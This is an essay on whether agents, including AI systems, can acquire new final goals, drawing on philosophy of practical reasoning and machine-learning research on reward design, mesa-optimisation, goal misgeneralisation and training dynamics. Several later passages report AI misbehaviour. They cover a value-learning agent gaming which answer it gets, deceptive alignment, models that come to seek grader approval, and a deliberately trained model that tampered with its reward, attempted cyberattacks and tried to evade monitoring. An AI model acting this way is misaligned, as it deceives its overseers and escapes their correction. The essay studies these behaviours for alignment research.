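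The description is accurate only if the machine's probabilities behave like beliefs about a settled fact. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows what happens when they do not. His agent is equally unsure whether the right thing to do is to bake cakes or to cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer first. If it acts without asking, it will choose the deaths, which have an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, against 0.5 for the cake. If it asks, it is equally likely to learn that cakes are right and bake one, for a value of 1, or to learn that deaths are right and cause three, for a value of 3. Asking therefore has an expected value of 2, so it asks.

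Now suppose that the agent can predict the answer, "cake". Asking will leave it valuing only cake, so one cake will score 1. Not asking will leave it half convinced that deaths are right, so three deaths will score 1.5. It therefore does not ask, and causes three deaths. A person with ordinary beliefs could not stay ignorant in this way, because someone who already knows what a letter will tell her gains nothing by leaving it unopened. Armstrong's remedy is to require that nothing the agent does can change the expected probability that a given candidate is correct, even when any further fact is taken as known. An answer can still move the agent from 50% to 0 or 100%, but the agent cannot gain by choosing which answer it will get.

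A sealed envelope meets this requirement because the machine cannot change what is inside. A criterion such as "whatever my programmer ends up telling me" may not meet it, since the machine could time or phrase the question to get the reply it wants. It would then be partly creating its goal to serve the values it already had, not just finding out what the goal is. Petersen sees a more general danger that he calls thinkful wishing, the counterpart of wishful thinking. An agent that can revise its goals in the light of its beliefs may drift towards goals that the world already satisfies, like the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach were sour.

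Armstrong also describes an agent that maximises one utility function until a transition its designers have arranged, then maximises another, and gains nothing by hastening or blocking the change. This agent acquires a new final goal in the replacement sense, but its designers chose both goals, and it has not learned anything about what to pursue.

### Making a vague end definite

When people are unsure what they ultimately want, there may be nothing written down that would settle the matter. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and the contractor Matra Transport spent about half a billion francs on Aramis, a transport system meant to carry each passenger between stations without changes or intermediate stops. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, uses Aramis as an example of an end too vague to act on. An enthusiast might want to build it at once, but no supplier could bid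 on a part until somebody had specified the system in more detail. Specificationism is the view that some practical reasoning consists of making a vague end more definite.

The philosopher David Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argued that Aristotle leaves room for reasoning about ends. The Greek phrase that translators often render as "means" literally refers to things that are towards the end, and Wiggins distinguished two kinds. Some help bring the end about, as a cloak keeps its wearer warm. Others are part of the end, as an evening with friends might be part of a good life. To deliberate about the second kind is to work out what the end consists of. Aurel Kolnai went further in his 1962 essay *Deliberation Is of Ends*, and Cammack cites him for the view that ends are all we choose.

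Cammack objects that this reading erases Aristotle's distinction between ends and things towards the end. If deliberating about what counts as the end is deliberating about things towards the end, it is hard to see what he was denying when he said that we do not deliberate about ends. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, raises an objection that does not depend on Aristotle. A man who wonders whether a maroon tie would look right may never have asked whether he should wear a suit. Similarly, someone who works out what a good life would consist of has not yet asked whether to pursue one.

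The most developed version of specificationism is Henry Richardson's. *Specifying ends*, a chapter of his book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), treats specification as an alternative both to deducing a conclusion from a rule and to finding means to an end. Specification differs from deduction because the ends and norms we start with are not strictly universal, so more specific versions do not follow from them. This raises the worry that one specification is as good as another. Richardson's earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), answers that the agent should look for the specification that best fits all her other ends.

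Petersen's test case is Ebenezer Scrooge, who hoards money at the start of Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* and spreads good cheer by the end. One could say that Scrooge replaced one final value with another and that, because the change was an improvement and no accident, he learned the new one. One could also say that he always wanted happiness and found out that he had been wrong about how to achieve it. Petersen accepts either description, since in both cases Scrooge ends up with a more exact idea of something he had grasped only vaguely.

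But the two descriptions lead to different predictions. Suppose a year of generosity had left Scrooge miserable. If happiness was his goal all along, and generosity only his latest view of how to get it, he would go back to his counting house. If he had come to value other people's good cheer for its own sake, he might carry on regardless. Dickens's readers probably expect him to carry on, which favours the view that he gained a new final goal. One could still say that Scrooge was always after a richer kind of happiness that includes being good to others. However, a loose enough idea of happiness could fit any change at all, just as one can always claim that a program that tampers with its own reward had a deeper goal from the start.

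The happiness Scrooge vaguely wanted may already have required generosity. In that case he discovered a fact about the goal he started with, as the machine does when it guesses what is in the envelope, and did not acquire a new one. If instead his vague end was compatible with both hoarding and giving, then specifying it added something new, and the end alone cannot explain why he settled on giving. Richardson's appeal to fit would explain this by Scrooge's other ends, such as his buried affection for his family. Specification can therefore produce an end that nobody explicitly supplied, though it relies on existing ends.

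### Ends that consist in acquiring ends

Schmidtz gives a different account, based on what he calls maieutic ends, from the Greek for midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by coming to have other ends. The old end need not be vague, and it need not survive once the person has the new one. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants to do something with her life but has no idea what. Her maieutic end is to settle on a career. She decides on surgery, goes to medical school and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake.

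Schmidtz distinguishes choosing an end from pursuing it, which answers the objection that surgery must then be only a means to settling on a career. Kate chose surgery in order to settle on a career, but she already has one, so that is not why she operates on patients. If she had become a surgeon for the prestige and later stopped caring about prestige, she would have lost her reason to continue. Her teenage wish to find a career disappears because she has achieved it, and she can lose that wish without losing her reason to continue.

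This answers Petersen's argument at its weak step. A standard can select an end and then drop away, so that the agent no longer pursues the end as a means to anything. The planner that adopted distance in order to save time, and went on ranking by distance after a new motorway had made that pointless, was a crude case of the same thing. Nothing about distance had come to matter to the planner, though, whereas Schmidtz thinks that Kate can grow into surgery until she finds it worth doing. (How she could be guided by a value she does not yet hold is the problem of aspiration.)

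Kate's wish to settle on a career belongs, for Schmidtz, to a broader maieutic end, that of finding things to live for. This one doesn't go away when she qualifies, since a person can always have more to live for. It therefore looks like the final goal that Kate was pursuing all along. Schmidtz offers three models of how it fits with the rest:

- People simply have the end of finding things to live for, and nothing justifies it.
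- Finding things to live for strengthens the will to survive, so it is a means to survival, which people want by instinct.
- Survival in turn becomes a means to the things that people have found to live for, so that every end in the circle serves some other end.

He prefers the third model because it leaves no end merely given. He compares the survival instinct to a launching pad, which has served its purpose once the rocket leaves it behind. This plausibly explains how a person could start from an instinct and arrive at ends that no longer depend on it. But each part of the circle is justified only by another part, and whether that is good enough is a question about the regress of standards in general.

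Schmidtz argues only that final ends can be rational as choices, which is a weaker claim than that the ends themselves are rational. Hume could agree with him, since Kate chose surgery by ordinary reasoning about how to get what she already wanted. Premise 4 of the numbered argument is right about the moment of choice, when Kate judges careers by how much they would give her to live for. But it wrongly implies that she can only value the chosen career as a means.

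Kate's choice can later distort the standard by which she made it. Schmidtz imagines a chess grandmaster who is completely satisfied with his life, partly because his devotion to chess has withered his capacity to care about anything else. By his own standard, he chose perfectly. Schmidtz says we can still criticise the choice, because a different life might have given him more to live for. The standard may also fail to settle which career Kate should choose. If several suit her equally well, Schmidtz says, the best she can do is pick one and hope to grow into it. Her end will be new, and she will have been sensible to acquire some end, but she will have had no reason to acquire that one over the others.

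### Whether deliberation needs an umpire

Someone who revises her ends to fit one another seems to need a rule for deciding which should give way. Suppose she wants some grapes and believes they are out of reach. She could keep the desire and look for a ladder, or keep the belief and let the desire fade. Petersen thinks neither the desire nor the belief has automatic priority, and that the outcome depends on what else she believes and wants. He compares this to seating guests at a wedding. The host gives each pair of guests a number for how well they get on, then looks for the arrangement with the highest total. Any guest may have to move to improve the whole.

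Richardson asked whether people can deliberate about final ends "without an umpire" and thought that they could. In *Reflective sovereignty*, a later chapter of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Richardson (1994) set out to show that a person can bring her commitments into order by seeking coherence without "covertly constructing a commensurating standard", a single measure that converts them all into amounts of the same thing. In a passage quoted in Eugene Garver's review of the book, he wrote that deliberation need not end at any particular place, and that it is "the sovereign deliberator who declares closure", not some ultimate principle.

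Petersen finds this sovereign dubious, because people are natural systems and a machine would have to do the same job. He proposes that coherence itself is the umpire. He suggests that, since the search for coherence shapes both an agent's beliefs and its desires, one could say that maximal coherence is the agent's true final goal, a fixed goal that it cannot learn.

If coherence were a final goal in the ordinary sense, Petersen's argument about learning would turn every other end into a means to it. Scrooge would be spreading good cheer to reduce the tension among his attitudes, and he might have reduced it more by ceasing to love anyone. A mind that cared only about paperclips would have fewer conflicts to resolve than a woman with children, a job and a conscience. Petersen sees part of this difficulty and says no agent could seek coherence purely for its own sake, because coherence must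 involve satisfying aims the agent already has. But then coherence alone cannot settle conflicts between aims, because the outcome also depends on which aims the agent started with and how much each of them counts.

Richardson has a difficulty too. If the deliberator has a reason for declaring closure, one can ask what standard makes it a good reason, and if she has none, her decision looks arbitrary. But this does not prove that she relies on a hidden measure. Armstrong notes that one can model any agent that makes decisions as maximising some utility function, possibly a very complicated one. Somebody could therefore always construct a measure afterwards that ranked the deliberator's choice highest, but this would not show that she had used it to choose. A program for seating guests does use such a measure, because its designer wrote the total into the search. A program that revised its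 aims by maximising coherence would likewise have coherence as a supplied objective.

Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, had to choose between staying at Columbia University and accepting an offer from Harvard. According to a well-known story, his colleague Ernest Nagel told him to apply his own theories, and Raiffa replied, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." Raiffa later said in an interview that he and his wife had scored the two universities on ten objectives and weighed the results. Petersen illustrates the problem with invented scores on three objectives. The totals here use three sets of weights, each listed in the order research, comfort, culture.

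| University | Research | Comfort | Culture | Weights 1, 1, 1 | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

Harvard scores two points higher than Columbia on research, two higher on comfort and five lower on culture. If the three weights must add up to 10, Harvard therefore wins when the weight on culture is below 20/7, or about 2.9, and Columbia wins when it is above. The Raiffas cannot find out which side of 2.9 they should be on by scoring the universities more carefully. They also cannot learn from the scores whether three is the right number of objectives, or whether eight points of comfort are as good as eight points of research. These are questions about what to want, and the couple would have to answer them before they could calculate which university to choose.

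They could look for a further standard by which to set the weights, but would then have to ask where that standard came from. They could pick weights at random, but Petersen thinks that people who agonise over such a choice believe one combination would be better for them and don't know which. He infers that a single complex value, something like happiness, lies behind the separate objectives. The agonising is only weak evidence for this, because people might believe that one combination was better even if nothing yet settled which one it was.

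Petersen would build machines on the same pattern, with many simple values, such as rewards for the sight of smiles and the sound of laughter, and rules for combining them. He hopes that such a machine would come to look for the one thing behind all these values. He concedes that the right mixture would be hard to find, and that with a superintelligent machine the first attempt might be the only one. Whoever chose the mixture would also be answering for the machine the question that the Raiffas had to answer for themselves.

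After doing the calculation, the Raiffas committed to the result in every way except formally, then waited a week to see how they slept. Petersen could say that their sleep was further evidence about a value that the ten scores had captured imperfectly. Richardson could say that they were finding out whether they were ready to declare the matter closed. On either account, a week of bad sleep would have been a reason to change the weights.

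## How optimisation creates systems with different objectives

The Raiffas could score two universities on ten objectives only because they already cared about things like comfort and interesting work. Such concerns come at least partly from natural selection, which favours whatever leaves more descendants but has produced creatures that care about many other things. Natural selection has therefore produced new objectives in the output sense, by creating other systems that pursue them. Computer scientists have found that training can do something similar to programs, and in programs they can measure the steps.

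### Natural selection and human motives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes evolution, to a first approximation, as a search that selects organisms by inclusive genetic fitness. This is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, through its own offspring and by helping its relatives. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out routines that worked for their ancestors. Humans also imagine outcomes and plan how to reach the ones they prefer, but they rarely prefer outcomes for the sake of their genes. They want food, affection and fair treatment. Someone who decides not to have children may get plenty of all three and still have very low inclusive genetic fitness.

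Selection acts on desires only through what they lead animals to do. An early human who wanted above all to spread her genes would have had to work out which berries, friends and quarrels served that purpose, without knowing what a gene was. Hunger and a taste for sweetness led her to ripe fruit. Affection for her child helped to keep it alive, and anger at unfair treatment discouraged others from cheating her, though the explanation for anger is among the harder ones to test. As long as conditions stayed the same, acting on these desires had much the same results as trying to leave descendants would have had. Contraception and cheap sugar have since changed those conditions, so people can now satisfy their desires in ways that don't help them leave descendants.

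Male long-tailed widowbirds, which live in Africa, have tail feathers about half a metre long. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) recounts a 1982 experiment in which the biologist Malte Andersson trimmed the tails of some males and glued the feathers onto others. The males with lengthened tails attracted more mates than those with shortened tails, although they did not hold their territories for any longer. The paper uses the tail as an example of a trait that spreads because it accompanies other good qualities. But the glued feathers attracted mates by themselves, so the females' preference seems a better example of a new standard. A female with this preference chooses mates by their tails, whatever the preference was originally good for.

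Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, and do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny. One difficulty is that they define an optimiser as a system that searches using an objective explicitly represented inside it. Evolution does not strictly meet this definition, because it has no measure written down anywhere. It does meet the looser definition of a process that keeps whatever scores higher, which is enough for the output sense.

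### Why a designer might reward something else

A person who builds an agent can write her measure directly into it, which evolution could not do. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto examined the assumption that she should. They used agents that learn by collecting reward, a number they receive after each action. They treated the reward as separate from the designer's measure and asked which reward would make the agent do best by that measure.

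In the notation of the route planner, let M be the designer's measure and x_A(N) be what an agent A ends up doing when its reward is N. The designer wants the N that maximises

M(x_A(N)).

As with the planner, another measure can beat M only if the search is imperfect, for instance because A has limited foresight or experience.

One of their simulated animals lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and its thirst kept returning. The designer's measure counted the moments when the animal was not hungry and gave no credit for drinking. The researchers ran a learning agent with many different rewards and scored each lifetime by that measure. The reward that scored highest also favoured not being thirsty.

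In a simplified version, an animal needs three steps to reach water and drink, and four more to reach food and eat. If it plans only four steps ahead and values only eating, every plan it can consider scores zero, so it has no reason to head for the water. If it also values drinking, it goes to the water, and from there it can plan far enough ahead to reach the food. The reward that differs from the designer's measure therefore gets the animal fed. An animal that could plan seven steps ahead would not need the extra reward, because it would see that drinking leads to eating.

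The same reasoning explains why evolution produced hunger and affection instead of a single desire for descendants, since no animal can foresee how many great-grandchildren it will have. The best reward also depends on the surroundings. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) used simulations to test a way of letting rewards change with an agent's environment, because a fixed reward can limit how well the agent adapts.

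### Red doors and coins

In most modern machine learning, nobody writes an agent's inner preferences at all. Programmers specify a measure, and a training procedure adjusts the many numbers inside a neural network so that the network scores higher. Hubinger and colleagues asked what happens if the resulting network is itself an optimiser. They distinguished three objectives:

- The base objective is the measure by which training selects a network.
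- The mesa-objective is the one the network uses in its own search, if it runs one. (*Mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*.)
- The behavioural objective is the one an observer would infer from perfect knowledge of what the system does.

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not search for ways to do so. It therefore has no mesa-objective, only the trivial behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap. People had already discussed optimisers arising inside other optimisers, under the name "optimization daemons", in relation to humans and evolution. The 2019 paper gave the idea its standard vocabulary and applied it to machine learning.

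Its main illustration is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. Training could produce an agent that seeks doors or one that seeks red things.

| Where the agent ends up | Score for reaching a door | Score for reaching something red |
|---|---|---|
| A red door, as in training | 1 | 1 |
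| A blue door | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that is not a door | 0 | 1 |

Only the case in the first row occurs in training, so both agents get the maximum score and training does not favour either one. Once training ends, the agent's choices no longer depend on the base objective. If we put an agent that seeks red things in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it will navigate skilfully to the furniture.

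Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported a real case in 2022. They trained an agent on a game in which it earned its reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent could still get through the level skilfully but used that skill to pursue the wrong goal.

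The agent in the coin game could run to the right because it ranks outcomes by how far right they are, or because it has a habit of running right. Only the first is an objective that the agent itself uses. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions the coin alongside a program for diagnosing pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. Nobody would conclude that hospitals were the program's goal. Both systems pass their training for reasons other than the intended ones, but this doesn't settle whether either system runs an internal search.

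### What decides which objective a system keeps

Since the door-seeker and the red-seeker earn the same score, something other than the score must determine which one emerges. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a "behavioral selection model", in which the outcome depends on both the consequences of each pattern of behaviour and how likely the pattern was before selection began. Redwood calls a pattern a "motivation" if it favours actions predicted to lead to a particular result. It uses the term to predict what an AI will do, without claiming that any part of the machine corresponds to a motivation.

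Researchers can study this closely in language models. A model first learns by imitating text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes one such model, the state of a model just before reinforcement learning partly predicts how it will behave afterwards. Its developers predicted better by adding a second factor, how much better than the alternatives a behaviour scores. They give the change per batch of attempts as

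Δθ = κη × π × Ā.

Here Δθ is the increase in the behaviour's log-weight, a number that determines how often the behaviour occurs. κη is a constant that depends on the training method, π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, and Ā is how far those attempts score above average. The developers compared their predicted reward gains with the actual gains across 318 training runs.

This formula shows how the tie in the maze can break. Suppose a new agent shows door-seeking in 20% of its attempts, shows red-seeking in 5% and wanders aimlessly in the rest. Both kinds of seeking have the same Ā, but door-seeking has four times the π, so it gains log-weight four times as fast. Its lead grows although it is no better. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates this "rich-get-richer" dynamic. Under natural selection, by contrast, if two kinds of animal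 leave equally many offspring, their proportions stay the same on average, and luck determines which one eventually takes over.

Selection cannot strengthen a motive that never occurs at the start. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes this point about training in general, since training can reward only motives that the model has tried out. In that respect selection works on what is already there, as Samuel would have expected.

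Selection can also spread a behaviour that the grader does not reward. Soubki and colleagues show that an equation the geneticist George Price published in 1970 for natural selection also applies to training:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs].

The score s is how strongly an attempt shows some trait, and ω is the factor by which training changes the probability of that attempt. The covariance Cov(ω, s) is positive if attempts with the trait tend to become more likely. The second term covers changes in an attempt's own score. It is zero for any trait one can judge from an answer's text, since the same text has the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. Suppose half of a model's answers have a trait, and training multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8. The covariance is then 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the trait's share rises from 50% to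 60%, whether or not the grader looked for it.

Soubki and colleagues first confirmed this in a simulation with 8,192 possible question-answer pairs. They kept the reward the same and varied how common a trait was at the start and its correlation with good answers. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In different runs, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. Each run had 100 rounds of 16 new questions, with eight attempts at each question. The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed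 almost every wrong one. The example they print has four options, so a model that often gets its sums wrong does better by following a suggestion that is right half the time than by guessing. The experiment shows how a reward for correct answers can produce deference, though the deference may be only a habit.

Aims that work on every type of task have a further advantage over habits that work on only one. *Physics of RL*, a post that presents a mathematical toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Reward-seeking here means reasoning explicitly about reward, as opposed to behaving in ways that earn reward without any thought of it. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 800 batches of attempts, and each type of task has its own trick, which already appears in 20% of attempts at it. Reward-seeking appears in 1% of attempts at every task and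 scores just as well as the tricks.

| Types of task | Batches for each type | Initial push for each trick | Initial push for reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 80 × 20% = 16 | 800 × 1% = 8 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 × 20% = 8 | 800 × 1% = 8 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 × 20% = 2 | 800 × 1% = 8 |

The calculation ignores how the percentages change during training, but it shows how a rare general motive can overtake many common tricks. If reward-seeking started at half the frequency, it would need twice as many types of task to catch up. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that the argument depends on whether a motive's gains on one task carry over to the others. It adds that a motive might also spread because it improves quickly with practice, even if it earns little reward at first.

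Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, puts such arguments into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the pressures in training that make traits more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several models and training methods. They argue that its measurements let researchers compare and test explanations that have so far been mostly qualitative.

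### What recent models come to pursue

Højmark and colleagues tested whether training makes models seek reward. They define a reward-seeker as a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, and a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

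A single answer like that is weak evidence, and models may not believe what they read in a prompt. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy of a model learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and that its developer prefers ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The contrast between grader and developer matters because a model that learned only that graders like comprehensions might assume that users like them too. The "grader gap" is the percentage of comprehensions the first copy writes minus the percentage the second copy writes. If the first used them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that followed its developer's preference over the grader's would have a negative gap.

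Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. When the documents set users, developers and a fictional European regulation against one another instead, the gaps stayed near zero, so the model had not just become more obedient to authority in general. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. What the model thought the grader rewarded had a far greater effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one.

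The researchers also checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks. That version had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 had learned the cheating behaviour less thoroughly, and its gap differed far less from that of its original.

These results are good evidence that training changed what guides the model. It is less clear that the model's objective departed from what training measured, because training measured the grader's score. The late model conflicts with what its designers intended, whereas a red-seeking agent conflicts with the reward itself. But a model could have earned the same score by caring about the users' problems, so the score alone does not explain why this one came to care about graders. Højmark and colleagues also leave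 open whether their models value the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Their test therefore cannot show that approval had become a final goal.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Richard Qi and colleagues, describes a stronger example that Anthropic researchers created deliberately. They trained a large model, which they named Hacker-Opus, on 80 sets of tasks that they knew a model could pass by cheating. In simulations, Hacker-Opus carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task at hand. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* adds that it behaved no worse than the ordinary model when nothing suggested that its work would be graded. It refused to help with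 a terrorist plot, for instance, but the researchers could get it to misbehave by telling it that a grader would score the result.

Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model became broadly immoral and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Training on one narrow task changed a model's behaviour almost everywhere, while training on another changed it only where the model expected a grade, and an observer could not have predicted which would happen from the tasks alone.

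Even saying that Hacker-Opus seeks reward may be too precise. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several similar motives just as seriously. For example, a model that wants a high score would usually act the same way as one that wants its work to look successful. To tell them apart, someone would have to find a situation in which the two motives lead to different actions, like the blue doors in the maze.

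### A means for the selector and an end for the system

According to premise 4 of the numbered argument, a measure selected for its score on M is a means to M. This is true for the simulated animal's designers, who favoured drinking because it led to more eating. But the animal drinks for its own reward. It has no information about the designers' measure, and nothing in its program ranks its reward by a further measure. The same objective can therefore be a means for whoever selected it and final for the system that pursues it. Schmidtz found a similar pattern in Kate's choice of surgery, but she had to outgrow her earlier end, whereas the designers can keep using meals eaten as their measure.

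Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that a search through a rich enough set of candidates may find one that is itself an optimiser with other aims, and that this candidate will have an incentive to appear to share the searcher's aim. Hubinger and colleagues call the result deceptive alignment. Such a system would treat a high score on M as a means to its own objective, because a low score might lead training to change that objective.

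A defender of the argument can reply that nobody authored a new objective. The outer measure never changed, and the inner one depends heavily on accident. If the doors in the training mazes had been green, the system that learned to seek red would have learned to seek green. More generally, a learned objective is not new where it agrees with M, and selection by M did not favour any difference between them.

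The reply works for the red-seeker. Selection explains why the agent reaches doors, while the colour of the paint and the agent's early tendencies explain why it seeks red. But the reply fails for the thirsty animal, whose reward was selected because it differed from the designers' measure. An agent with limited foresight scores higher on M if it also cares about something else, and every animal has limited foresight. This is probably a large part of why hunger and affection exist, so luck doesn't explain all the novelty.

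The defender is still right that the system with the new objective did not author it. Singh, Lewis and Barto did compare rewards and pick the best, which satisfies premise 2, but they picked it for another system. Evolution compares organisms and ordinary training compares networks, but neither compares objectives. If "create a new standard" is meant only in the output sense, which does not require an author, the conclusion of the numbered argument is false. But the animal never chose to value water. Its reward is a supplied objective, and its search for water depends on that reward just as the planner's search for routes depends on minutes.

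## Agents that choose their own goals, and whether a fixed standard always remains

The simulated animal would have had more control over what it valued if it could have picked its own reward. Researchers have begun to design agents that do something like this, choosing a goal, pursuing it for a while and then choosing another. Each agent needs some way of choosing. If that way never changes, the agent is like the planner that adopted travel time because that measure kept the most customers. It still has a supplied objective, which governs how it chooses its goals. This doesn't show that every goal-choosing system must have a fixed objective, because the argument covers only agents whose way of choosing never changes.

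### Choosing goals by expected surprise

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) presents a mathematical model of an agent that selects its own goals. The agent selects them using what Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, calls a subjective function, a higher-order objective whose output depends on the agent's internal state, including what it has learned so far.

The agent moves between states, which could be the rooms of a house, and picks one of them as its goal, g. The reward R_g(s) is 1 if s is the goal and 0 otherwise. The value V_g(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in s and pursues g as it does now. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, as in the model of Everitt and colleagues. If γ is 0.9 and reaching the goal ends the episode, a goal one step away has a value of 0.9 and a goal two steps away 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

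The agent also keeps its own estimate of each value, written V̂_g(s), which it learns from experience and which may be wrong. At every step it can compare its estimate with how things now look:

δ = R_g(s) + γ × V̂_g(s′) − V̂_g(s).

Here s′ is the next state, and δ is the prediction error, which is positive when things go better than the agent estimated. The agent picks the goal with the highest expected sum of these errors, discounted in the same way as rewards. Most of the terms in the sum cancel, because each later estimate enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As long as the agent doesn't revise its estimates on the way, what remains is

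U_g(s) = V_g(s) − V̂_g(s).

| Goal | Value V | Agent's estimate | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised, one step away | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Unpractised, two steps away | 0.81 | 0.2 | 0.61 |
| Impossible to reach | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

An agent that chose goals by V would choose the practised goal every time, whereas Gershman's agent chooses the unpractised one. Suppose its estimates on the way to that goal are 0.2 at the start, 0.3 after one step and 0.5 at the goal. The three prediction errors are then 0.07, 0.15 and 0.5, and their discounted sum is 0.07 + 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.61, as in the table. With practice, the agent's estimate at the start rises to 0.81, U falls to zero and the agent looks for another goal.

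Gershman thinks that people choose goals in a similar way, particularly in play. In an experiment by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz, four- and five-year-olds entered a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within easy reach and others so high that the children had to jump. Most of the children told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while those invited to play a game tended to jump for a high one. We would expect this from the model, because jumping has a less predictable result, though the children may also have jumped because it is fun.

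The model does not fully explain how the agent chooses the unpractised goal. To prefer that goal, the agent must expect it to go better than the agent's own estimate. But if the agent has good grounds for expecting that, it should raise the estimate, and the expected surprise would disappear. The agent seems to need a second source of forecasts, such as a record showing that unfamiliar goals usually turn out easier than they look. Gershman notes that the agent has to anticipate which goals will surprise it, and that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

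### Five criteria and a guard against self-deception

In a narrow technical sense, Gershman writes, any subjective function is as good as any other. He gives five criteria for preferring some of them:

- The agent should cover a broad range of goals and not cycle among a few.
- It should expand that range efficiently, by favouring goals it can now achieve and moving on once it has achieved them.
- It should be able to choose goals with the same machinery it already uses to pursue them.
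- It should not be able to do well by deceiving itself.
- Its choices should not depend on awkward decisions about how to describe its state, such as whether to include hunger.

The fourth criterion is there because an agent that picks its own rewards might declare every state rewarding and live in permanent bliss. Gershman's guard is that the agent would soon learn to expect the bliss. If every step brings a reward of 1 for ever and γ is 0.9, the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Once the agent's estimate has also reached 10, U is zero, and almost any new goal would be more attractive. The agent could keep itself surprised by learning slowly, but Gershman points out that slow learning would lower the value it actually obtains. This matters to the agent in a fuller version of the model, which scores a goal by

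αV + (1 − α)U,

where α is a number between 0 and 1.

The two guards partly work against each other. If α is 0.1, bliss that the agent fully expects still scores 0.1 × 10 = 1, while the unpractised goal scores 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.61 = 0.63. An agent that compared the two directly would choose the bliss. In the simplest version of the model, this option doesn't arise because the agent can make only one state rewarding at a time. Gershman suggests that people may differ in α, which may make some more prone to self-deception than others.

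The five criteria are Gershman's own, and the agent has no access to them. It uses U to compare goals but has no way to compare U with other subjective functions. U is subjective because two agents with the same formula will choose different goals if they have practised different things, but it is still a supplied objective. The goals an agent selects by U also remain means to surprise, since it drops each goal once that goal stops being surprising. Schmidtz's Kate does not treat surgery this way. If she chose her goals by U, she would give up operating once her operations reliably went as well as she expected.

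### Systems that write their own scoring functions

Gershman contrasts his agent with earlier programs that learn their own objectives but whose designers tie that learning to success at some task. He does not count those objectives as truly subjective. Several recent research systems also tie the learning of objectives to task success, and their designers are fairly explicit about what they hold fixed.

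*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system that designs things like drugs and magnets. An inner loop searches for designs that score well on the current objectives. In an outer loop, several language-model agents study the results, propose new objectives and write programs to score them. The designers included the outer loop because they think a fixed score is usually an imperfect stand-in for what scientists want, and that a search will exploit the difference.

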